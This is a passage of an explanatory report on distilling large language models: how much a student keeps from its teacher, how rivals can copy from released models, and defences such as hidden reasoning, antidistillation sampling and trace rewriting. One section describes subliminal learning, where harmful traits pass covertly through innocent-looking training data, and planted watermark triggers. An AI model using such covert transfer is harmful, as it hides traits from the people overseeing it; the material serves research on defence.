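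Researchers call this the *capacity gap*. It depends on the amount of training as well as on model size. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that giving the student more training changes which teacher is best for it. The mid-training experiment had a similar result. With standard distillation, the student averaged 31.9 on reasoning when taught by the 13-billion-parameter teacher and 36.1 when taught by the 7-billion-parameter one.

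Busbridge and colleagues also found that, with enough data or computing, ordinary training always caught up with distillation, though this took more of either for larger students. A developer that had to train a teacher just to produce one student did better to spend the whole budget on the student. Distillation was more efficient when the teacher already existed or had other uses, which is usually true of a lab's best internal model.

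These experiments cover students that match a teacher's probabilities during pretraining. They suggest that a lab with a much better teacher won't automatically get a much better student, at least without making the student larger or training it for longer. For the same reason, outsiders can't work out from the student's scores how strong a withheld teacher is. The experiments don't show how much better than its student a frontier lab's teacher could be, or whether the same limit applies to fine-tuning on written solutions.

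### What an equal score can hide

So far the measure of what a student keeps has been its test score. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that even a student with the same score as its teacher may have lost important abilities. Researchers often treat equal scores as evidence that the student has kept the relevant ability, which Wang calls the "retention assumption". But a test measures only some of what a model does, and training constrains only what the developer compares between the two models, so anything else can change without affecting the score.

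A teacher and a student can get the same test score but make different mistakes. If each gets 90 out of 100 questions right, they may fail on the same ten questions or on ten completely different ones. In the second case, one is right and the other wrong on 20 questions. The scores also don't show how confident each model was, or whether it would have detected its mistakes.

Wang collects earlier findings of such hidden losses. A student can give the right answers but be worse at estimating how likely it is to be wrong. It can also become less robust to unusual or hostile inputs, handle rare cases badly, or fail to recover from its own errors. For example, Awal, Rochan and Roy tested distilled models of program code by rewriting the input programs in ways that didn't change what they did. The students' behaviour differed from their teachers' in up to 62% of cases, and ordinary accuracy scores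 had not shown this difference. The 62% figure is the worst result, and the models were built for narrow programming tasks, so it is weak evidence of how often a general chatbot would differ from its teacher.

Wang's paper is an argument supported by a review, with no new experiments. It considers several objections, including that everybody already knows distillation loses something. Wang replies that this is a reason to report the important losses, and proposes that developers publish a short statement of what they measured, what the student lost and why the loss is acceptable. Wang accepts another objection, that a difference isn't always a loss because a student may correct its teacher's faults, and also agrees that the main score may be enough for a narrow, low-risk task.

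The logical point is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that the hidden losses are large. Finding out requires measuring them, which developers often don't do. DeepSeek tested R1 on factual recall, following instructions, long documents and real software bugs, but published results for its student models only on maths, science and programming problems.

### Long tasks and rare knowledge

Hidden losses are likely to matter most on long tasks, because small differences compound. Suppose a teacher gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and its student 98%, and that any mistake ruins the task. They would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but on a task with 50 steps, the teacher would succeed 61% of the time and the student 36%. If the teacher could also notice and repair half its mistakes, its success rate would rise to 78%. It is hard for a student to learn this skill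 from examples that contain few mistakes.

Real tasks are more forgiving than this, and the evidence is mixed. GPT-5.4 mini did nearly as well as the full model at operating a computer, which takes many steps, but much worse at keeping track of details in a long text. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, text-trained students also recovered less of the gap on software engineering than on shorter tasks. On-policy distillation largely avoided this shortfall, so the loss on long tasks may depend as much on the training method as on the student's size.

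Rare knowledge is harder to keep in a small model, because each fact has to be stored separately and may come up only a few times in training. The student can sometimes make up for this by searching the web. But in OpenAI's tests on Humanity's Last Exam, tools raised GPT-5.4's score to 52.1% and the mini's to 41.5%, which narrowed the gap only from 11.6 points to 10.6. The smaller model may also lack the knowledge it needs to search in the right places and recognise the right answer.

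## How much can a rival learn from the student alone?

A rival that can query only the released student can probably learn much of what it could have learned from the withheld teacher, at least in subjects such as maths and programming, where answers are easy to check. In small experiments, models sometimes learned more from a smaller or weaker model than from a stronger one. A large rival would probably lose more than a small one by not having the teacher, but it also has more ways to improve on what it copies. Nobody appears to have published a direct test at the scale of a frontier lab.

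### The information limit

A theorem of information theory, the *data-processing inequality*, limits what the rival can copy. Suppose that everything the rival learns about the teacher comes through the student:

teacher → student → rival

In that case:

I(teacher; rival) ≤ I(teacher; student)

Here I(X; Y) is the *mutual information* between X and Y, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Whatever the training method, the rival's model can't contain more information about the teacher than the student does. It will usually contain less, because the rival sees only a sample of the student's answers.

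Suppose the teacher has memorised the results of 1,000 coin flips that nobody else recorded, and the student has learned 700 of them. A rival that asks the student about every flip can learn at most those 700. It has to guess the other 300, so it would get about 850 right on a test of all 1,000, and better training wouldn't help.

If the coin flips are replaced with 1,000 equations, of which the student can solve 700, the rival can't get the teacher's solutions to the other 300 from the student. But it can try to solve them itself, put each result back into the equation and keep the ones that work. The theorem limits how much the rival can copy, but not how good its model can become. The rival could end up solving all 1,000 without violating the inequality, because the extra solutions would come from the equations and not from the teacher.

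The rival has usually trained on much of the same public text as the teacher, so it has a lot of the teacher's knowledge before it queries the student. Only knowledge that exists nowhere outside the lab, such as the contents of private training data, is really like the coin flips.

### Improving on the student's answers

A rival can use rejection sampling, keeping only the student's answers that pass a check. The check adds information about the problem that didn't come from the student, but this filtering does not always help. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build training data for reasoning models, mostly by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 examples at a time. None of the many filtering methods gave a significant improvement, possibly because a solution with a wrong final answer still contains many correct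 steps. Collecting up to 16 answers to each question did help, because it produced a much larger training set.

A rival can also combine several models. *AM-Thinking-v1* (Ji, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese property company Beike did this to correct errors in public maths data for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model of the same name. Beike had DeepSeek-R1 answer each problem several times and compared its most common answer with the official one. When the two differed, Beike asked OpenAI's o4-mini and changed the official answer if o4-mini agreed with R1.

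A rival can improve the student further with reinforcement learning. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied it to the students that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The 32-billion-parameter student's average score on the AIME 2024, the AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench rose from 57.8% to 72.8%. It scored higher than R1 on both AIME exams and roughly matched it on LiveCodeBench, although R1 has about 20 times as many parameters.

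Distillation probably made this possible. The student's base model reached only 47.0 on AIME 2024 when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning without a teacher. The two companies used different training recipes, so distillation may not explain the whole difference, but it likely matters because reinforcement learning can't strengthen successful attempts that the model never makes.

Ji and colleagues kept only maths and programming problems that their fine-tuned model solved sometimes but not always. During training, the model made 16 attempts at each problem. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will succeed at least once in 16 attempts only 1.6% of the time. If copied examples raise the chance per attempt to 5%, that figure rises to 56%. So even a mediocre source of examples can be very useful if it gets the rival's model to the point where it can learn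 from its own attempts.

The Skywork result is strong evidence that outsiders can beat a withheld teacher's score. However, He and colleagues had the student's weights and could train it directly. A rival without those weights would first have to train its own model on the student's text. The tests also covered only maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Using reinforcement learning to improve on the student is much harder for something like legal advice, because somebody has to judge which answers are good.

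### A worked example

To see what withholding costs the rival, suppose that the teacher scores 80 on some test, the student scores 70, and the rival's model scores 50 before training. These numbers are invented. The rival's new score depends on the gap recovered:

new score = 50 + gap recovered × (source's score − 50)

| Source | Gap recovered | Rival's new score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60% | 68 | 18 |
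| Student | 60% | 62 | 12 |
| Student | 90% | 68 | 18 |

The student is 20 points ahead of the rival, and the teacher is 30 points ahead. If the rival recovers 60% of the gap to whichever model it learns from, it gains 12 points from the student or 18 from the teacher. It therefore gains two-thirds as much from the student as it would from the teacher, and this fraction is the same at any recovery rate, as long as the rate is equal for both.

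If the rival learns from the student and closes 90% of the gap to it, it scores 68, the same as if it had learned from the teacher and closed 60% of that larger gap, so withholding the teacher hasn't lowered its score. In general, the two scores are equal when the rival closes 1.5 times as large a share of the gap with the student as it would with the teacher. If it could close more than two-thirds of the gap to the teacher, it would have to outscore the student to match that result, which it is unlikely to do by imitation alone.

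The rival's starting score matters a lot. The next table keeps the recovery rate at 60% for both sources.

| Rival's starting score | After learning from the teacher | After learning from the student | Share of the gain that still arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56 | 50 | 83% |
| 50 | 68 | 62 | 67% |
| 65 | 74 | 68 | 33% |
| 70 | 76 | 70 | 0% |

Withholding the teacher therefore hurts the strongest rivals most. A company far behind can gain nearly as much from the student as from the teacher, while a company that has almost caught up with the student has little left to learn from it. This general pattern should hold, but the zero in the last row is too low. Two models with equal scores often fail on different questions, so a rival that can check answers could still learn from the student on questions its own model gets wrong.

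So the cost of withholding depends largely on whether learners recover more of the gap from a source closer to their own level.

### When a smaller source teaches better

In *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019) found the same capacity gap in image classifiers, where a small student got worse once its teacher became too large. To help the student, they distilled the large teacher into a medium-sized "teacher assistant", then distilled the assistant into the student.

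| Test | Student with no teacher | Taught directly by the large teacher | Taught by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 70.16% | 72.57% | 73.51% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 41.09% | 44.57% | 44.92% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 65.20% | 66.60% | 67.36% |

On all three tests, the small student did better when it learned from an intermediate "assistant" model than when it learned directly from the large teacher. The best assistant was roughly halfway between teacher and student in accuracy, not in size. Chains of several assistants also worked, and assistants distilled from the teacher taught better than assistants of the same size trained without a teacher.

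Mirzadeh and colleagues explain this with a bound on the error that each step of distillation adds, which in simplified form is:

added error ≤ C ÷ nᵅ + ε

C measures the learner's complexity, n is the number of examples, and ε is the error that remains because the learner can't represent its source exactly. The exponent α lies between ½ and 1 and is smaller when the source is harder to learn from. Suppose C is 1, n is 10,000, and ε is negligible. A hard step with α = 0.5 adds an error of up to 0.01, while an easier step with α = 0.75 adds up to 0.001. Two easy steps then add at most 0.002, a fifth of the maximum for one hard step.

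This argument shows how a detour can help, but it doesn't prove that a detour always will. It compares upper limits on the error, not the errors themselves, and it assumes that the two ε terms for the short steps add up to no more than the one for the long step. The measured gains over direct distillation were also small, between 0.35 and 0.94 percentage points. Each figure was the best test result from 120 trials with different settings, so luck could account for part of the gains. Fang and colleagues warn that a detour can also do harm, because errors can spread from one stage to the next.

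These students also had the full output probabilities. The assistant has an advantage partly because a very accurate classifier is nearly certain of its answers, so its soft targets contain little information about the other categories. That part of the advantage doesn't apply to a rival that sees only text, because it gets no soft targets from either model.

Small language models sometimes learn more when a mid-sized model is placed between them and the teacher. *LANTERN* (2025), a paper on software that matches people to jobs, tested a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 0.5-billion-parameter student on writing explanations for each match. Direct distillation gave the student a score of 0.7136 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words its text shares with a reference. Distilling the teacher into a 3-billion-parameter model first, and then distilling that model into the student, raised the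 score to 0.7721. But this was a single narrow task, and sharing more words with the reference doesn't make an explanation more accurate.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested learners of many sizes. They used two Qwen2.5 models, one with 72 billion parameters and one with 3 billion, to write solutions to problems from a set of 7,500 maths questions. They then fine-tuned each learner on one model's solutions or the other's and averaged its scores on five maths tests.

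| Learner | Taught by the 3-billion model | Taught by the 72-billion model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 20.4 | 16.9 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 33.0 | 32.2 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 42.3 | 48.9 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 49.9 | 52.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 53.0 | 59.5 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 53.3 | 57.6 | +4.3 |

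The smallest learners did better with the smaller teacher, while every learner with at least 7 billion parameters did better with the larger one. Similarly, long reasoning traces lowered the scores of learners with up to 3 billion parameters, compared with short solutions, but raised the scores of larger learners.

The kind of text mattered even more than the size of the model that wrote it. The 32-billion-parameter learner scored 73.0 after training on long reasoning traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size, but only 59.5 after training on ordinary solutions from the 72-billion-parameter model. For a learner of this size, a smaller model that shows its full reasoning can be a much better source than a larger one that doesn't, so it matters whether a released student's reasoning is visible.

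### A weaker source can beat a stronger one

Factors other than a model's size also affect how easily another model can learn from it. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher for their 7-billion-parameter model than DeepSeek-R1, even though it scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 on the tests where they wanted their model to improve.

Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, made a similar comparison with a larger learner. They collected answers to the same 1.89 million questions from AM-Thinking-v1, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, rerunning each model on each question until its answer passed an automatic check. They then trained three copies of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, one on each set of answers.

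| Source | Source's parameters | Source, AIME 2024 | Learner, AIME 2024 | Source, AIME 2025 | Learner, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-v1 | 32 billion | 85.3 | 84.3 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 85.7 | 79.4 | 81.5 | 62.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 79.8 | 70.9 | 70.0 | 52.8 |

On AIME 2025, AM-Thinking-v1 scored 7.1 points below Qwen3-235B, but a model trained on its outputs scored 10 points higher than one trained on Qwen3-235B's. If Qwen3-235B had been a withheld teacher and AM-Thinking-v1 the only model on sale, withholding the stronger model would not have hurt a rival training on these outputs, and might even have kept it from choosing the worse source.

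Recovery rates on AIME 2024 are also high. With the base model's score of 47.0 without a teacher as a rough starting point, the learner recovered 97% of the gap to AM-Thinking-v1, 84% of the gap to Qwen3-235B and 73% of the gap to R1.

Tian and colleagues point out that AM-Thinking-v1's answers had the lowest *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 2.5 means that the model predicts the next token about as well, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely ones. Measured with a 32-billion-parameter model, AM-Thinking-v1's answers averaged 2.5, R1's 2.9 and Qwen3-235B's 3.0. The more predictable text may have been easier for the learner to imitate.

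This comparison overstates how much a rival could learn from a released student, represented here by AM-Thinking-v1. AM-Thinking-v1 and the learner share a base model, which makes them unusually well matched, but a real rival would normally start from its own. The team that built AM-Thinking-v1 also ran the comparison, and the learner had full reasoning traces, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic hide.

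Still, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who works on open models, reports a similar experience. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026), he writes that the leading open projects have had great difficulty updating their training methods to use the strongest models as teachers. In his experience, the best teacher is often "a smaller, surprising model", and he concludes that the models behind successful distillation may not be the most advanced ones. If that is right, a company that withholds its most capable model may be withholding one that rivals couldn't easily have used as a teacher.

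### Chains of three language models

None of these experiments compares how much a rival gains from a teacher with how much it gains from that teacher's student. The closest results come from experiments run for other purposes.

In one, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, were testing a way to make a model's answers less useful for copying. To measure its effect, they also needed a learner trained on unaltered answers. The model whose answers they collected was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student of R1, and the learner was Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. So their baseline is a real case of second-generation distillation:

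DeepSeek-R1 → 7-billion-parameter Qwen student → 3-billion-parameter Llama learner

The 7-billion-parameter student scored 72% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and professional subjects. A learner trained on the student's reasoning traces scored up to 52%. In another example, the student scored 90% and the learner 65%. In both cases, the learner reached about 72% of the student's score.

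These figures don't include the learner's score before training, so they don't show how much of the gap it recovered. With a hypothetical starting score of 30% on MMLU, the learner's rise to 52% would have recovered about half the gap, but with a hypothetical 45%, it would have recovered only about a quarter.

Savani and colleagues also had the student choose its words more randomly, which lowered its MMLU accuracy by about 4%. The learner still reached 52%, so a source can get slightly worse without making its learner worse. This is mildly encouraging for a rival that has to use a student instead of its teacher, although random wording is a different kind of weakness from lacking an ability.

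This experiment differs from the commercial case in several ways. The learner was less than half the size of its source, while a serious competitor's model may be as large as the student or larger. Savani and colleagues limited answers to about 1,000 tokens on MMLU, but the R1 reasoning examples that DeepSeek used to train its students were often several times as long. They trained only a small add-on to the learner instead of changing all its parameters. Above all, they didn't train the same learner directly on R1, so nobody can tell how much the intermediate step reduced its performance.

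Li and colleagues' experiments include another such chain. They trained two 3-billion-parameter learners, one Qwen and one Llama, on answers from a model they call "Deepseek-R1-32B", presumably the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student of R1. The Qwen learner averaged 33.5 across the five maths tests, compared with 43.4 when trained on short solutions from an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Llama learner scored almost the same with either source (33.3 and 33.1). Long reasoning traces are evidently a poor choice for some small learners, whether the traces come from the original teacher or from its student.

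A chain of distilled models may also reduce the variety of what a model writes. *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* (2025) describes a chain of small language models with 1.7 billion, 360 million and 135 million parameters. It argues that students concentrate on their teachers' most likely outputs, so their text is more fluent but covers less of what the teacher could have written. A rival would then find it harder to get rare knowledge and unusual solutions from a student than common ones.

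A proper test would train the same large learner on the teacher's answers, on the student's answers, and on neither, using the same questions each time. A frontier lab could do this with its own models, and an outside researcher could try it with R1 and its students. However, no such experiment appears to have been published for a learner near the frontier.

### Why a large rival is different

Most of the learners in these experiments have at most a hundredth as many parameters as a frontier model, so the results probably understate how much a large rival loses by learning from a student instead of its teacher. A small learner does badly with a strong teacher because it can't follow the teacher's reasoning, so it loses little when the teacher is unavailable. A large rival could have made better use of the teacher.

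*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this more directly by showing each learner the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution written by a larger model and testing whether it could finish the solution correctly. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded 71.0% of the time on average, and one with 4 billion succeeded 91.9%. If this trend continues, a frontier-sized rival should be able to follow nearly all of a teacher's reasoning. In line with this, DeepSeek's full-sized base model did slightly better after fine-tuning than the version of R1 that had written its training examples.

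How much a rival can learn also depends on its own base model. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined distillation on multiple-choice medical questions. Before distillation, the base model answered each question 64 times. The table counts the questions where its most common answer was wrong, separating those where the correct option was its second most common answer from those where the correct option never appeared.

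| Test | Fixed by distillation when the correct option was second | Fixed by distillation when the correct option never appeared |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 123 of 196 (63%) | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| MedMCQA | 225 of 712 (32%) | 4 of 287 (1%) |
| MedBullets5 | 22 of 47 (47%) | 4 of 78 (5%) |

Distillation mostly helped the learner choose answers it already gave some of the time, and rarely taught it answers it had never given. A large rival with broad pretraining will already answer more questions correctly some of the time, so it should gain more from the same text. But the experiment used only multiple-choice questions on one subject, and a rival could train on far more varied text.

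A well-funded rival also depends less on copying. Lambert writes that fine-tuning on another model's outputs is only the start of a long process, in which developers generate and filter more data and then use extensive reinforcement learning. He thinks distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. In his view, distillation is probably most useful when a company enters a field where its competitors are far ahead and needs some initial examples.

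To break even, then, a large rival would need a much higher recovery rate from the student than from the teacher, but similar rates seem more realistic. In the worked example, it would get about two-thirds of the possible gain by imitation, or less if it had already nearly caught up with the student. It could make up some or all of the rest through reinforcement learning in subjects where it can check answers. It would do worse on obscure facts and long tasks that the student handles badly, because the student can't write good examples of them.

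This is an inference from small models, and the two-thirds figure depends entirely on invented scores. Epoch AI is similarly tentative about distillation in general, guessing that copying from frontier models narrows a tenfold disadvantage in computing "several times" but doesn't eliminate it. It also says that withholding the most powerful models is one limit on how far rivals can get this way.

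### Can hidden signals carry more than the text shows?

The rival seems to have another route to the teacher's abilities. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can pass on traits through text unrelated to them. A model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers then also preferred owls. Harmful behaviour was passed on in the same way, even when the data looked innocent.

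A preference for owls can pass from one model to another through a list of numbers, so a student's ordinary answers may also contain hidden traces of its teacher. Cloud and colleagues found that this kind of transfer occurred only when the two models shared the same base. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a proof that helps explain this. If both models start from identical parameters, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any data, can't move the student further from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own loss.

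A simplified calculation shows why. Let *d* be the small change that gave the teacher its preference for owls, written as a list of changes to all its parameters. Let J be a table of how the model's outputs on some text respond to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about J*d*. If a copy of the base model trains to remove this difference, with a squared-error loss and a step size of η, its parameters change by:

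student's change = η Jᵀ J *d*

To find out whether this change points in the same direction as the teacher's, multiply the two together:

*d* · (η Jᵀ J *d*) = η |J*d*|²

A squared length is never negative, so the student either moves along *d* in the teacher's direction or does not move along *d* at all. Since *d* contains everything that changed in the teacher, the student can pick up the preference for owls along with the habits visible in the numbers.

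The calculation doesn't hold when the models have different bases. The same position in the two lists of parameters can then have completely different functions, so there is no reason for copying the numbers to make the second model favor owls. A rival that trains its own base model can therefore learn a method shown in the student's solutions, but it can't expect to pick up hidden traits.

The rule may have exceptions. According to DAIR.AI's summary of *Subliminal Learning*, the later version in Nature includes an experiment on handwritten digits in which a trait passed between models with different starting parameters. But simple image classifiers are very different from language models, and Nature Asia reports that the language-model experiments used simple traits, such as favourite animals and trees. Those experiments don't show that a hidden signal could carry a skill as complex as mathematics.

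The effect may also be fragile when the models do share a base. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it in downloadable models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The effect was strongest with medium-sized additions and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% afterwards, but only 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training. They couldn't examine OpenAI's models this way because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

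*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* follows a hidden trait through ten generations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each generation started from the same base model and trained on the previous generation's output. The trait's internal trace faded by only about 7% with each doubling of the number of generations, yet with no system prompt, the tenth generation never showed the trait in its answers. A rival could recreate these conditions only if it had the student's original base model, for example because the lab had published the weights.

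## What do hidden reasoning and altered outputs take away from a rival?

A lab that releases a student model can still limit what a rival learns from it by hiding the student's reasoning or altering its text to make it worse training material. In the main results of tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, models trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 73% to 89% as high as models trained on the full traces. A rival therefore learns less when the full reasoning is hidden, but can still learn a lot. Altered outputs did more damage in academic experiments, though only to small models.

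### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

Suppose a model trains on the question "What is 17 × 24?" If it sees only the answer, "408", it mostly learns to write "408" after that question. A reasoning trace might read "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408". Each step follows easily from the text before it, and the same procedure works for 17 × 26.

Writing out the steps also lets the model do more computation, since it does a roughly fixed amount for each token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learner has a 5% chance of giving the right answer immediately, but an 80% chance of getting each of three steps right. If it writes out the steps, it succeeds about 51% of the time.

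On harder problems, a trace also includes failed attempts and how the model detected the failures. A summary may reduce a long search for a bug to one sentence about where the bug was, omitting most of what a learner would need to search for the next one. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls traces a prime target because they reflect how a model reaches its answer.

### Full traces against summaries

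On November 20, 2026, OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which describes an experiment on this question. The details below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

1. An "Astra-class" model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks.
2. OpenAI trained two copies of another model on this work. One copy learned from the full reasoning, and the other from the summaries that customers see.
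3. Both copies then had a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.
4. OpenAI gave both copies two cybersecurity tests. One of them, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as the programs used in browsers.

The reasoning budget in the table is the amount of output each model could use, in weighted tokens.

| Test | Stage | Reasoning budget | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
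|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | before reinforcement learning | about 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | after | about 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | after | about 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | before | about 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | after | about 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

With the largest budget, full traces gave better results than summaries on both tests. Reinforcement learning narrowed the summary-trained model's deficit on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 points to 7.8, but its deficit on ExploitBench grew from 6.4 points to 9.8.

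With the small budget, the model trained on summaries did better. The other model may have learned to reason at length and used up the budget, although the scores alone can't confirm this. A rival that wanted a cheap model with short reasoning might lose little by having only summaries.

OpenAI concluded that protecting reasoning traces limits how much ability transfers to the learner, and it plans to repeat the experiment with other learners and training methods. The experiment is useful because it compares what a rival gets with and without the hidden text. But without the learner's score before training, nobody can calculate how much of the gap the training closed. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that hiding the reasoning works.

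Anthropic found a smaller difference in ordinary programming. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%.

These differences may shrink with more training. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences look effective straight after distillation but fail once the learner goes through reinforcement learning. It also found that a rival can gain as much without the full hidden traces as with them. OpenAI's learners had only a light round of reinforcement learning, and a serious competitor would do far more.

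### Choosing tokens that harm a learner

*Antidistillation sampling* lets a lab show a model's reasoning while making it poor training material. Savani and colleagues change how the model picks each token, so that it is more likely to pick tokens that would make a model trained on them worse at some test. Because the lab doesn't know what model a rival will train, it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in.

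The obvious way to find harmful tokens would be to train the stand-in for one step on each possible next token, then measure how much worse it did on the test. With a vocabulary of a hundred thousand tokens, that would mean a hundred thousand tests for every token the model writes. For a small training step of size η, however, the harm is approximately:

harm of token i ≈ η × (∇loss · ∇log p(i))

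Here ∇loss is the direction in which changing the stand-in's parameters raises its loss on the test fastest, and ∇log p(i) is the direction that makes token i more likely fastest. The product is large when the two directions agree. Since the order of the two terms doesn't matter, the lab can work backwards. It makes one copy of the stand-in slightly worse at the test and another slightly better, then checks which tokens the worse copy finds more likely:

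Δᵢ = [log p(i; θ + εg) − log p(i; θ − εg)] ÷ 2ε

θ stands for the stand-in's parameters, g for ∇loss and ε for a small number. The lab makes the two copies once, in advance, and runs both for each token the source model writes. The source then picks its next token with these probabilities:

probability of token i = (1 ÷ Z) × exp(log pᵢ ÷ τ + λΔᵢ)

In this formula, pᵢ is the source's ordinary probability, τ is the temperature, λ sets the strength of the effect, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

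In the earlier tea example, suppose training on "cup" would help the learner (Δ = −1), while training on "mug" or "shoe" would harm it (Δ = +1). With τ and λ both at 1, the probabilities change as follows.

| Next token | Ordinary probability | With antidistillation sampling |
|---|---|---|
| cup | 87.9% | 49.5% |
| mug | 11.9% | 49.5% |
| shoe | 0.2% | 0.9% |

The model now writes "mug" as often as "cup", but "shoe" is still rare because the original model gave it such a low probability. A reader would hardly notice, but thousands of such choices can mislead a model trained on the text.

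Of the models described earlier, the R1 student was the source and the small Llama model was the learner. The stand-in was a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. With antidistillation sampling, the source lost about 4 points on MMLU and the learner's score fell from 52% to as low as 40%. More random wording that lowered the source's score by the same amount hadn't lowered the learner's. The method worked even though the stand-in and the learner came from different model families, which matters because a lab would have to guess what its rivals were training.

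In another comparison, the teacher could still score 70% while the student trained on its outputs ended up scoring lower than before training. Making the teacher's wording more random had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's own accuracy fell to 20%.

Four points is still a large loss for a commercial product. GPT-5 led GPT-5 mini by only 3.4 points on GPQA-Diamond, so a lab could lose as much quality by protecting its model as by selling a smaller one.

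### Rewriting the trace

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) objects that antidistillation sampling often produces unnatural or incoherent text when it is strong enough to work. In the paper's method, the teacher model writes its trace normally, and a second language model rewrites it before the customer sees it. The rewritten trace has to keep the correct answer and make sense, but be less useful for training.

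The simplest version just tells the second model to do this. A better version searches for a good instruction. One model proposes several, and the researchers give each a score:

score = average over the stand-in learners of (accuracy after original traces − accuracy after rewritten traces)

The proposing model sees the earlier instructions with their scores and tries to improve on them. The researchers also tried calculating changes to the trace directly, in the numerical form that models process, but this risks tailoring the changes too closely to the stand-ins.

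Rewriting with the optimised instructions reduced learners' accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the source's accuracy stayed the same or improved. Stronger learners lost more, perhaps because they were better at picking up the faulty reasoning. If this holds at larger sizes, rewriting would do the most harm to the large rivals that could otherwise learn the most from a trace.

However, 61.3% is the best result, and the experiments assume a rival that copies one model by supervised fine-tuning. A real competitor would mix that model's text with other data and add reinforcement learning, which could correct some of the flaws learned from it.

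Rewriting can also plant a *watermark*, a hidden association that makes a learner give a particular response to a certain prompt. The lab can later query a suspect model to check for the association. Ma and colleagues detected these watermarks with few queries and almost no false alarms. A watermark could help the lab prove where the rival's training data came from, but it doesn't reduce what the rival learns.

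It is unclear whether any lab uses these methods in a commercial product. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was developing safeguards to make its outputs less useful for copying without making the product worse for customers, but it didn't say how the safeguards would work.

The silent safeguards that Anthropic announced with Claude Fable 5 are a related case. They change prompts or the model's internal calculations, according to the passage quoted by Willison (2026), and Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. However, it listed its measures against distillation separately, among those that users could see.

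### What the companies' figures count

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives "early evidence" that new protections cut distillers' data collection by around 90% to 99%. The company restricted access to Claude's reasoning, added classifiers that detect attempts to extract it, and set tighter limits for accounts that keep trying. It also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began.

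Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. That figure doesn't cover ordinary answers, which a rival can still collect, and it presumably can't include extraction that Anthropic failed to detect.

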